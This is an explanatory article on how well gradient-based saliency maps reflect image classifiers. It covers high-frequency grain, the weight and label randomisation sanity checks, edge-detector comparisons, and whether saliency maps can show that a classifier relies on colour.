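| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |

Filtering raised most scores, though it lowered the score of Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt. RISE, the best black-box method on ResNet-50, reached 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered raw gradient took less than one second. Filtering made almost no difference on another measure, which compares the values in the map with the drop in the classifier's score when random sets of pixels are removed.

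Muzellec and colleagues also scored meaningless maps, some with a smooth blob in a random place and others with the blob's pixels scattered over the image:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |

On deletion alone, the raw gradient barely beat random scattered pixels, probably because removing pixels from all over an image quickly makes it unrecognisable. Overall, the measure gives scattered maps slightly higher scores, so FORGrad's gains can't come from a general preference for smoothness. They might still come partly from a subtler bias, since adding pixels in connected patches may reveal a recognisable part, such as an ear, sooner than adding equally relevant pixels one by one. Scores also depend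 on what replaces the removed pixels. With random noise, the faithfulness of unfiltered Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 fell from 0.24 to 0.06.

Higher faithfulness also doesn't mean a map shows finer features. In one example, the best cutoff for gradient × input was 10 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, that cutoff removes any repeating pattern with a period shorter than about 22 pixels, including the narrow stripes of a distant zebra.

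### Can the grain carry signal?

Architecture alone can produce fine grain, as the untrained ResNet-50 shows, so grain in a map is not evidence that the network recognises texture. Real edges and stripes also contain high frequencies, so not all high-frequency detail is noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017) warns that methods for suppressing high frequencies in generated images also discourage legitimate edges. Architecture can't be the only cause of grain, because adversarial training makes a network's maps much cleaner.

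Muzellec and colleagues call the gradient's high frequencies non-informative, partly because of a test that used the gradient in a straight-line approximation to predict the network's output after a small change to the image. With the high frequencies filtered out, the gradient predicted the output almost as well as the original did, while gradients made of zeros, noise or shuffled values did much worse. But the result depends on which changes the test includes. A smooth brightening affects the predicted score only through the gradient's low frequencies, while a change that alternates from pixel to pixel affects it only through the high ones.

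A checkerboard pattern can accurately reflect how the network responds to its input. In the stride-2 example, brightening a pixel with the weight −1 lowers the output. Herdt and colleagues replaced most of the strided convolutions in several trained networks with smoother downsampling, and trained the replacements to imitate the originals. The maps became less noisy, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. For maps of hidden layers made with DeepLift, a method that compares activations with those for a reference image, insertion scores improved by 2.1% on average, but deletion scores got 11.8% worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may really depend on some positions more than others because of the stride.

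Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue more generally that grain reflects a network's reliance on high-frequency information. They trained convolutional networks with a rounded version of ReLU, which has no sharp corner at zero. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the average frequency of the raw gradient maps fell from 0.390 with ordinary ReLU to 0.202 with the rounded version, on their scale. SmoothGrad reduced the ordinary network's average only to 0.286, and it smoothed the map without changing the network. They call the mismatch this creates between the map and the network an "explanation gap".

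When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the networks for longer, those with the most rounded ReLUs reached lower validation accuracy. This fits the idea that sharp responses help recognition, but they acknowledge that rounded ReLUs are also harder to train. They also found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, greatly increases the high frequencies, which makes it another architectural source of grain besides pooling and stride.

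Mehrpanah et al. and Muzellec et al. disagree less than they seem to, because they define faithfulness differently. Mehrpanah et al. compare a map with the exact gradient, so any smoothing counts as a loss of faithfulness. Muzellec et al. remove or add many whole pixels, so a map can score better after losing detail that matters only for tiny changes to the image. Neither measure shows whether the lost detail included the texture the network uses.

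### Patch grids in vision transformers

Gradient maps from vision transformers have a different kind of grain. These models cut the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and convert each patch into a list of numbers before combining information across patches through an operation called attention. For 16 by 16 patches, the conversion is equivalent to a convolution with 16 by 16 filters and a stride of 16, so each pixel is multiplied only by the weights for its position within the patch. The gradient inside every patch is therefore a mixture of the same fixed patterns, in proportions that can change abruptly at patch borders.

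*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found this grid in gradient maps that show how the pixels of training images influence a prediction. The vision transformer's maps consistently had a visible patch structure, unlike those of two ResNets. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a finer texture in gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. The texture lines up with the windows, though this was observed by eye, not measured.

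SmoothGrad's noise doesn't move the patch borders, so averaging over it doesn't blur them. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the image that are also slightly shifted and rotated, and sometimes mirrored. It undoes the shifts, rotations and mirroring on each map before averaging, so structure that follows the object lines up across the copies while the fixed grid blurs out.

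One test of the maps used mosaics of four photographs from different classes and measured the share of positive importance that fell on the correct photograph. A uniform map would score 25%. Across four vision transformers, gradient × input scored 30–33%, SmoothGrad 30–34% and DAVE 51–66%.

The averaging is only part of the method, so these scores don't isolate the effect of removing the grid. DAVE also treats the network's internal multipliers, such as attention weights, as fixed when it computes derivatives. If a layer multiplies x by itself, the true derivative at x = 3 is 6, but DAVE holds one factor fixed and gets 3. DAVE's maps are cleaner partly because they leave out some of the network's sensitivity to the pixels.

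## Do the outlines in a saliency map come from the network or from the photograph?

Some saliency maps look like a line drawing of the object. A clear outline around a bird may not mean that the classifier recognised the bird's shape, because an edge detector produces a similar picture without any classifier. An edge detector is a short program that marks the places where brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels, so its output depends only on the photograph.

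In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with the output of an edge detector. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge detector's output most. They also set everything except the edges in a photograph to zero and computed new maps. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full photograph.

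A saliency map's resemblance to an edge drawing doesn't show whether the outlines come from the network or the photograph, because the classifier may use edges, and an accurate map would then look the same. Adebayo and colleagues therefore changed the network while using the same photograph.

### Replacing the trained weights

The weight randomisation test compares a map from a trained network with one from the same network after some or all of its weights are replaced with random numbers. If every weight is random, an outline in the second map can't come from anything the network learned.

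Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and randomises the weights layer by layer towards the pixels until no trained weights remain, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. Independent randomisation randomises one layer and leaves the others trained. They also tested smaller networks, some convolutional and some multilayer perceptrons, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). A multilayer perceptron has no filters and connects every unit in its first layer to every pixel.

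Four measures compared the maps before and after. Each gives 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Absolute rank correlation | The order of the pixels by size, ignoring the sign |
| SSIM (structural similarity index) | The average, contrast and pattern of values in small patches |
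| HOG similarity (histogram of oriented gradients) | The directions of the edges in each block of the map |

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights changed. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also compared a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays with one whose weights were completely random. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable pictures for the two networks.

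In the maps from Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the bird in one photograph was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity also indicated that the maps still resembled the originals. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, a change that someone looking only at the map's brightness would miss.

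### Trained filters below random layers

Cascading randomisation leaves the lowest filters trained until its last steps, so Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even a perfectly accurate map should keep some of its structure until then. They kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five seeds, and computed maps with a method that passes the score backwards layer by layer. The maps still showed the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers, and still left out a lake surface, skin and grass.

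If the trained filters don't respond to smooth water, no later layer, trained or random, can make the score depend on it.

Randomising a single layer of a ResNet can change even less, because skip connections carry activations past the layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. If the network's output hardly changes, an accurate map should hardly change either.

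This is a good objection to tests that randomise only part of a network, but it doesn't explain why the maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even after all the weights were randomised.

### How noise affects the similarity scores

Binder and colleagues' other objection concerns SSIM. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.1 and a constant of 0.001, the factor is then 0.001 / 0.201, or about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and printed new random numbers every time would therefore do extremely well on the test.

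As a calibration, Adebayo and colleagues compared the raw gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and every similarity measure averaged within 0.002 of zero. Two unrelated samples of noise also score close to zero, so a low score between the trained and random networks' maps could mean that both networks produced only noise. The change in the raw gradient maps is therefore weak evidence that the original maps showed anything the network had learned.

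SSIM can also rate smooth maps as similar when they differ. On Inception v3, it scored Grad-CAM near the top of the scale, along with the two guided methods, although Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps did change. A likely reason is that an enlarged Grad-CAM map varies very little within a small patch. Both variances and the covariance are then tiny compared with C₂, so the factor is close to 1 even when the maps differ.

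### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues' label randomisation test compares the saliency maps of networks trained on correct labels with those of networks trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labelled "8". They trained the second group until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing.

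The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. The guided backpropagation maps also changed but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Many signs changed in the gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

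A visible digit in the saliency map is weaker evidence against the method when the network has memorised its labels than when its weights are random. Only the strokes distinguish one MNIST image from another, so a network has to respond to them even to memorise labels. But the outline can't be evidence that the network learned what a 3 looks like.

### Why a handwritten 3 appears in every map

The digit survives in gradient × input because the method multiplies by the image. MNIST digits are white on black, and black has the value 0. Two background pixels and two stroke pixels are enough to show the effect:

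| | Background | Background | Stroke | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 5 | −2 | 3 | −4 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 6 | −2 | −3 |
| Gradient × input, random network | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

Both networks have their largest gradient on the background, where multiplying by the input erases it. In absolute value, both products show a bright stroke on a black background. The products differ in sign at the first stroke pixel, so the signed rank correlation can fall to zero even though the pictures look the same.

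Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed gradient × input maps of a handwritten 3 for several classes. The 3 was clearly visible in every map, including those for "5" and "7". But the signs of the values depended on the class. In the map for "7", positive values tended to fall on pixels where a 7 would have ink.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by removing the multiplication from Integrated Gradients, which leaves only the average gradient along the path. They then randomised an Inception network from the top down. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the full method. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the digit nearly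 disappeared from the maps.

This counters the claim that Integrated Gradients ignores the network. The gradients depend on the weights, but multiplying them by the image hides that dependence. Some of the drop in SSIM may only reflect extra noise in the maps, but it is hard to explain the digit's disappearance that way. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so its outlines need another explanation.

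Gupta and Arora proposed a different remedy, which compares the classes at each pixel. A positive value stays in the map only if it is higher than the values for every other class, and a negative value only if it is lower. All other pixels become zero. When they randomised any one layer of VGG-19, the map was almost blank.

That result follows largely from arithmetic. In a random network each class is equally likely to win a pixel, so with 1,000 classes about 99.9% of the pixels become zero. The method therefore passes the test, but the pixels that remain in a trained network's map are still multiplied by the image.

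### How a random filter draws edges

Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a tiny network that applies one random 3 by 3 filter, passes the results through a ReLU, and sums them to get the score (sum-pooling). The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that touch that pixel, counting only the positions where the ReLU is on.

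A single row of pixels with the filter (2, −3, 2) works in the same way. The row below changes from dark to bright between pixels 4 and 5 and continues on both sides:

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ReLU | on | on | on | off | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

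On flat areas, dark or bright, all the ReLUs are on, so the gradient is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. At the edge, the ReLU at pixel 5 is off. This removes the weight −3 from the gradient at pixel 5, which rises to 4, and a weight of 2 from the gradient at each neighbouring pixel, which falls to −1. In absolute values, the map is 1 everywhere except for one bright line at the edge, where it is 4. With the opposite filter, (−2, 3, −2), only the ReLU at pixel 5 is on, and the gradient is zero outside pixels 4 to 6.

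A real network has many filters, and later layers add some of their outputs and subtract others. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a final layer with random positive and negative weights. They proved that with enough filters the raw gradient approaches noise that contains little information about the image. The edges in the one-filter example depend on sum-pooling, which gives every filter position the same positive weight.

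### Image recovery by guided backpropagation

For the same random network, Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class one chooses.

A patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0) shows why. A random filter (w₁, w₂) is on for this patch only if w₁ is positive. Among the filters that are on, w₁ therefore has a positive average, while w₂ is as often negative as positive and averages zero. Adding up these filters gives a multiple of the patch (1, 0).

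The true gradient adds some of these filters and subtracts others, according to the random weights of the final layer, so on average they cancel. Guided backpropagation blocks the paths with negative weights, so it only adds filters, and their sum reproduces the patch. Repeating this for every patch reproduces the image. The one-filter network with sum-pooling has no negative weights to block, so the true gradient and guided backpropagation give the same map.

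The number of filters needed depends on their size, because a small patch has few values to recover. For 3 by 3 filters on colour images, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most about a thousand filters. They extended the result to max pooling and to deeper random networks. The result explains how Adebayo and colleagues could get the same X-ray picture with and without training.

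The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, because their filters no longer point in all directions equally. A patch that activates none of the filters disappears from the map, so the map recovers only part of the photograph. Flat surfaces activate few filters, which may be why guided backpropagation usually shows outlines rather than the whole photograph. In a trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map of a tabby cat stayed almost the same when they switched to the logit of a randomly chosen class, while the raw gradient map changed greatly.

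### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' choice of images distorted the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and an ImageNet photograph usually has one object near the centre. A trained network should respond to that object, and a random network may too because nothing else stands out. Their saliency maps can then be similar even if the method describes both networks accurately.

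They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. For each network, guided backpropagation and the raw gradient highlighted the object that determined the answer.

Another task placed two small ImageNet pictures together in random positions, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the picture from one group of classes, which included espresso. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a ResNet-18 with random weights, and of one trained only on ordinary ImageNet, highlighted both pictures.

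Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye and presented examples rather than similarity scores. The examples are enough to refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, but they don't show that the lines it draws within the highlighted object come from the network. Training probably determines which patches appear in the map, while the detail inside them comes from the photograph. A guided map of the espresso could correctly identify the relevant picture and still trace the rim of the cup only because the rim is an edge.

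The same distinction may explain a result that Binder and colleagues found surprising. They replaced image regions with a blurred copy and measured how well each kind of map predicted the effect on the classifier. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the raw gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the weight randomisation test. It could have done well by finding the right region or by finding edges, because blurring destroys edges and most classifiers need some of them. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, so it can't separate the two explanations.

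### The randomisation test in 2026

Researchers still use the weight randomisation test, usually in a partial form. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and left all its convolutional filters trained. They cite Binder and colleagues' criticism and treat the test as one diagnostic among several. Their comparison includes DeconvNet, an older relative of guided backpropagation that also blocks negative values during the backward pass, and their own method, SplitCAM, which splits a network into two parts with only non-negative weights.

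| Map | HOG similarity | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient × input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM (six settings) | 0.724–0.804 | 0.096–0.729 | 0.148–0.319 |

Which maps appear to have changed depends on the measure. DeconvNet's maps hardly changed under HOG similarity and rank correlation, but they changed more than Integrated Gradients' maps under SSIM. SplitCAM seems more sensitive to the weights than the raw gradient does under SSIM, but much less sensitive under HOG similarity. The raw gradient has a higher rank correlation than gradient × input, probably because the software takes absolute values of the raw gradient by default.

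In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomised ten layers, chosen at random, in networks trained to classify pets. They measured change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so 0 means no change. Across four convolutional networks (two ResNets and two DenseNets) and two vision transformers, the change was 0.73–0.89 for the raw gradient, 0.67–0.80 for Integrated Gradients and 0.53–0.69 for Grad-CAM.

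Integrated Gradients changed less than the raw gradient in five of the six networks, as one would expect if the multiplication preserves part of the image. The low values for Grad-CAM may partly reflect its smoothness. Ten layers are about half of a ResNet-18 but only a tenth of a ResNet-101, so the networks are difficult to compare.

After randomisation, the raw gradient changed by 0.998 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and by 0.848 for one trained only on the pets. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that this pretraining makes the maps depend more on learned weights. But the pretrained network's gradient may just have become noisier, since lost structure and added noise both lower a correlation. Neither paper reports this test for guided backpropagation.

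### Images with known informative pixels

Randomisation tests show whether a map depends on the weights, but not whether it marks the right pixels, which are unknown for ordinary photographs. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, therefore made artificial images in which the informative pixels are known. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same benchmark and describes 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing a tetromino (a Tetris piece made of four squares) on a background of noise. Only the shape depends on the class.

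Clark and colleagues tested saliency methods on one linear and three nonlinear classification problems. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors. These methods also assigned importance to pixels with no statistical relationship to the class.

The comparison with edge detectors is the most informative about outlines because an edge detector can find the border of a tetromino without access to the classifier. A saliency map that locates the shape equally well therefore gives no evidence that the shape came from the classifier.

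The false positives are harder to interpret, because a pixel unrelated to the class can still improve a classifier's accuracy. Suppose pixel A contains a signal plus some noise, and pixel B contains only the same noise. The best class score is A − B, which removes the noise, and its gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B. Pixel B is called a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues' benchmark counts any importance given to B as an error, since B alone contains no information about the class. But the classifier does use B and would be less accurate without it. A map can therefore score low on this benchmark because it misrepresents the classifier, or because it correctly shows that the classifier uses the background to cancel noise.

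### What a visible outline proves

The evidence that an outline provides depends on how the map was made:

| Map | Likely source of a visible outline | What the outline proves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient and SmoothGrad | The trained weights, or edges that switch ReLUs on and off | If it disappears when all the weights are random, training produced it |
| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients | Multiplication by the image | Nothing, unless it remains when the multiplication is removed |
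| Guided backpropagation | Partial recovery of the photograph | At most which object affects the score, not which of its edges do |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The guided backpropagation picture | No more about edges than guided backpropagation does |
| Grad-CAM | None, because the map is too coarse for a fine outline | Only the approximate region can be informative |

Of the maps in the table, only the raw gradient has outlines that are reasonably good evidence about the network, and only after a test shows that they disappear when the weights are completely random. The test should compare the pictures as well as the similarity scores, since added noise lowers the scores even if a faint outline remains. An outline that passes shows that the class score is sensitive to small changes along the object's edges in that trained network. The test doesn't show whether the outline would return after training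 from another seed, or whether the classifier relies on the object's global shape.

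## Can a saliency map show that a classifier uses colour?

The usual saliency map can't show that a classifier uses colour, because Simonyan and colleagues' rule for combining the three channels discards colour. The full gradient contains some evidence about colour, but displaying it as separate red, green and blue maps can make it look easier to interpret than it is.

### Two pixels that look the same in the map

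| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (red, green, blue) | (0.9, −0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| Largest absolute value | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 2.7 |
| Change in score if all channels rise by 0.01 | 0 | +0.027 |
| Change in score if red rises by 0.01 and green falls by 0.01 | +0.018 | 0 |

The score responds to the difference between red and green at the first pixel and to brightness at the second, yet both pixels are equally bright in Simonyan and colleagues' map. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article about Integrated Gradients, instead sums the three channels and takes the absolute value of the total. Applied to these gradients, that rule would make the first pixel black, although the classifier is sensitive to colour at that pixel and not at the second.

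*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that researchers have no agreed rule for combining a saliency map's colour channels into one value per pixel. It tests ten rules and reports the best one for each explanation method and evaluation measure. The benchmark uses questions about computer-generated scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A network may need colour to find the right sphere, but the benchmark was designed to assess location rather than colour values, so it checks only whether the map highlights that sphere.

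### Separating brightness from colour

A simple way to keep the information is to split each pixel's gradient in two. The average of the three derivatives gives the brightness part, and the remainder is the colour part. For a gradient of (0.9, 0.3, 0), the average is 0.4, so

(0.9, 0.3, 0) = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) + (0.5, −0.1, −0.4).

The brightness part measures the response to an equal change in all channels. The colour part, whose components sum to zero, measures the response to changes that leave the channels' total the same. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths, 0.48 and 0.42, add up to the gradient's squared length, 0.90. Colour accounts for 47% of the squared length here, compared with 100% for the first pixel in the table and 0% for the second.

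*Saliency Maps* explains that the signs of the gradient show which change in colour would raise the score, not which colours the image contains. On a green leaf, a gradient of (0.9, −0.9, 0) for red, green and blue means that the score would rise if the leaf turned slightly redder and less green.

The split between brightness and colour depends on how brightness is defined. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, convert photographs to grey with the formula 0.29 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A network that began with this conversion would be colour-blind, but its gradient at every pixel would be a multiple of (0.29, 0.587, 0.114), so the equal-weight split would attribute 26% of the squared gradient to colour. Using the grey formula to define brightness corrects this, but then the second pixel in the table gets a colour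 share of 26%. That is reasonable, because raising blue and lowering green can change the score while leaving the grey value unchanged.

A single gradient is also unreliable evidence about whether a classifier uses colour. Smilkov and colleagues tracked one pixel's derivatives while changing the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier stayed correct throughout, but the red, green and blue derivatives fluctuated strongly. It is therefore safer to average the signed gradients over many noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, and then split the average by colour channel.

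### Strong responses on coloured objects

A saliency map that highlights a red poppy in green grass doesn't show that the classifier used colour, because the petals also differ from the grass in brightness, outline and texture.

An accurate heat map may not reveal that a classifier uses colour, even when it certainly does. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) uses generated images of cell-like shapes in ten classes, three of which contain rectangular cells that differ only in the main colour of their borders. A colour-blind network would have to guess among those three classes, which would limit its accuracy to about 80%, but the three networks in the study reached 95–99%. The paper's reference map for these cells gives the border a value of 0.9 and the rest of the cell 0.4. The same map would be correct if the classes differed in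 the thickness of their borders instead of their colour.

Showing the three channels as separate maps helps with raw gradients, but it can mislead when the method multiplies the gradient by the image. Suppose a network responds only to brightness, with a gradient of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the pixel is red, with values of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Gradient × input gives (0.45, 0.05, 0.05), so red appears nine times as important as green only because the pixel is red.

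### Black pixels and the choice of baseline

Gradient × input assigns no importance to black pixels, and neither does Integrated Gradients when its baseline is a black image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a photo of a killer whale that the network Inception V4 classified correctly. The map doesn't highlight the black parts of the whale, although they may well matter to the classification. Choosing another colour for the baseline only moves the problem to pixels of that colour.

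The baseline also determines which channel gets the credit. Suppose the score is red minus green, and the pixel is pure red, with values of (1, 0, 0):

| Baseline | Credit to red | Credit to green | Credit to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over many random colours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total credit is always 1. The map assigns credit to the presence of red when the baseline is black, and to the absence of green when it is white. Both maps are correct relative to their baselines, so the channel with the most credit is not necessarily the one the classifier uses most.

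The article compares several alternatives to a single-colour baseline. A blurred copy of the photograph is a poor choice for studying colour, because the middle of an evenly coloured petal hardly changes when blurred and so gets little credit. Replacing each pixel value with the furthest possible one gives a baseline that still contains a lot of information about the photograph. Random colours avoid both problems, but some pixels will match any one baseline by chance, so one has to average over many baselines.

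Experiments in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this dependence on pixel values can hide what a network has learned. The researchers trained networks to separate animals from vehicles in photographs stored as hue, lightness and saturation. For one group of networks, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs, so that lightness was a clue to the class. These networks learned to use the clue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class.

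Four of the five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave the lightness channel a larger share of the importance in lightened photographs and a smaller share in darkened ones. This happened whether or not the network had learned to use lightness as a clue. The difference in share between lightened and darkened photographs was somewhat larger for networks that had learned to use it, so training had some effect, but far less than the photograph did.

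In a related experiment, Clark and colleagues added a pale watermark to some photographs of cats and dogs, then reversed the encoding so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark. The pictures still contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. With the normal encoding, Integrated Gradients assigned more importance to the watermarked area when the watermark was present. With the reversed encoding, it assigned less importance to that area when the watermark was present, at least in networks whose training images included watermarks.

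Clark and colleagues didn't test the raw gradient, which should be less vulnerable. If two networks compute the same scores from opposite encodings, their derivatives differ only in sign, so taking absolute values gives identical maps.

### Accuracy without the original colours

Removing colour from the photographs is a more direct way to find out whether a classifier needs it. Singh and colleagues trained networks on photographs in their original colours, then tested them on the originals, grey copies, and copies with the colour channels switched, which turns a red strawberry blue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two versions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, one trained from scratch and the other starting from weights learned on ImageNet.

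| Dataset | Scratch: original | Scratch: grey | Scratch: switched | ImageNet: original | ImageNet: grey | ImageNet: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 61.4 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 47.5 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
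| Oxford Flowers | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |

The flower classifier trained from scratch lost more than four fifths of its accuracy on grey images, while the STL-10 classifier lost less than a tenth. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other convolutional networks and concluded that colour dependence has more to do with the dataset than with the architecture. A saliency method that reveals colour use should therefore give very different results for the flower and STL-10 classifiers.

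Part of the loss may occur because the altered images are unfamiliar to the classifier. By Singh and colleagues' measure, converting images to grey changed the distribution of pixel values about twice as much for flowers as for pets. Switching the channels is an even less specific test because it can change brightness as well as hue. For example, when a pure red pixel becomes pure blue, its grey value falls from 0.29 to 0.114.

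The flower classifier could have been trained to depend less on colour. Singh and colleagues started with the ImageNet weights, trained the network on flower photographs with randomly altered colours and switched channels, and then trained it on the original photographs. Its accuracy on the originals was 97.2%, almost the same as with ordinary training, but its accuracy on grey images was 85.4%, compared with 64.8% with ordinary training. The grey images evidently contained enough information to identify most of the flowers.

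These results date from 2020 and come from fairly small networks.

### Explanations drawn in colour

Some networks can produce explanations that look like coloured drawings of the object. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, built such networks by replacing the usual weighted sum with

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

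Here x is the input to a filter, ŵ is the filter's weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the two align. With B = 2, a filter keeps 90% of its weighted sum if the cosine is 0.9, but only 30% if it is 0.3. To produce high scores for the right class, the network has to learn weights that resemble patterns in the images.

B-cos networks also have six input channels instead of three: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. In the ordinary encoding, black is (0, 0, 0) and can't contribute to a weighted sum. An almost black pixel, (0.001, 0, 0), also points in the same direction as pure red, (1, 0, 0). With six channels, these two pixels become (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which point in different directions. Every pixel's values add up to 3, so dark and bright pixels have the same amount of signal.

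For any one image, with the cosine factors held fixed, the whole network computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. Böhle and colleagues turn the six weights at each pixel into a colour by rescaling each pair, a colour channel and its complement, to add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.06 for red and 0.02 for its complement become 0.75 and 0.25, so the pixel's red value in the drawing is 0.75. If its green and blue values are both 0.2, the pixel looks red. They draw only pixels that contribute positively to the score, and make those with small weights more transparent.

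A red pixel in the drawing shows that the network's weights for that image favour red over its complement, but not that the network would fail on a grey photograph. Training pushes the weights to match the whole pattern, so they may reproduce an object's colours even when its shape would be enough to classify it. Böhle and colleagues' main numerical test arranges images of different classes in a grid and checks whether the positive contributions fall on the right image. This tests only location, so the colours in the drawings still need to be checked against the network's accuracy on grey images.

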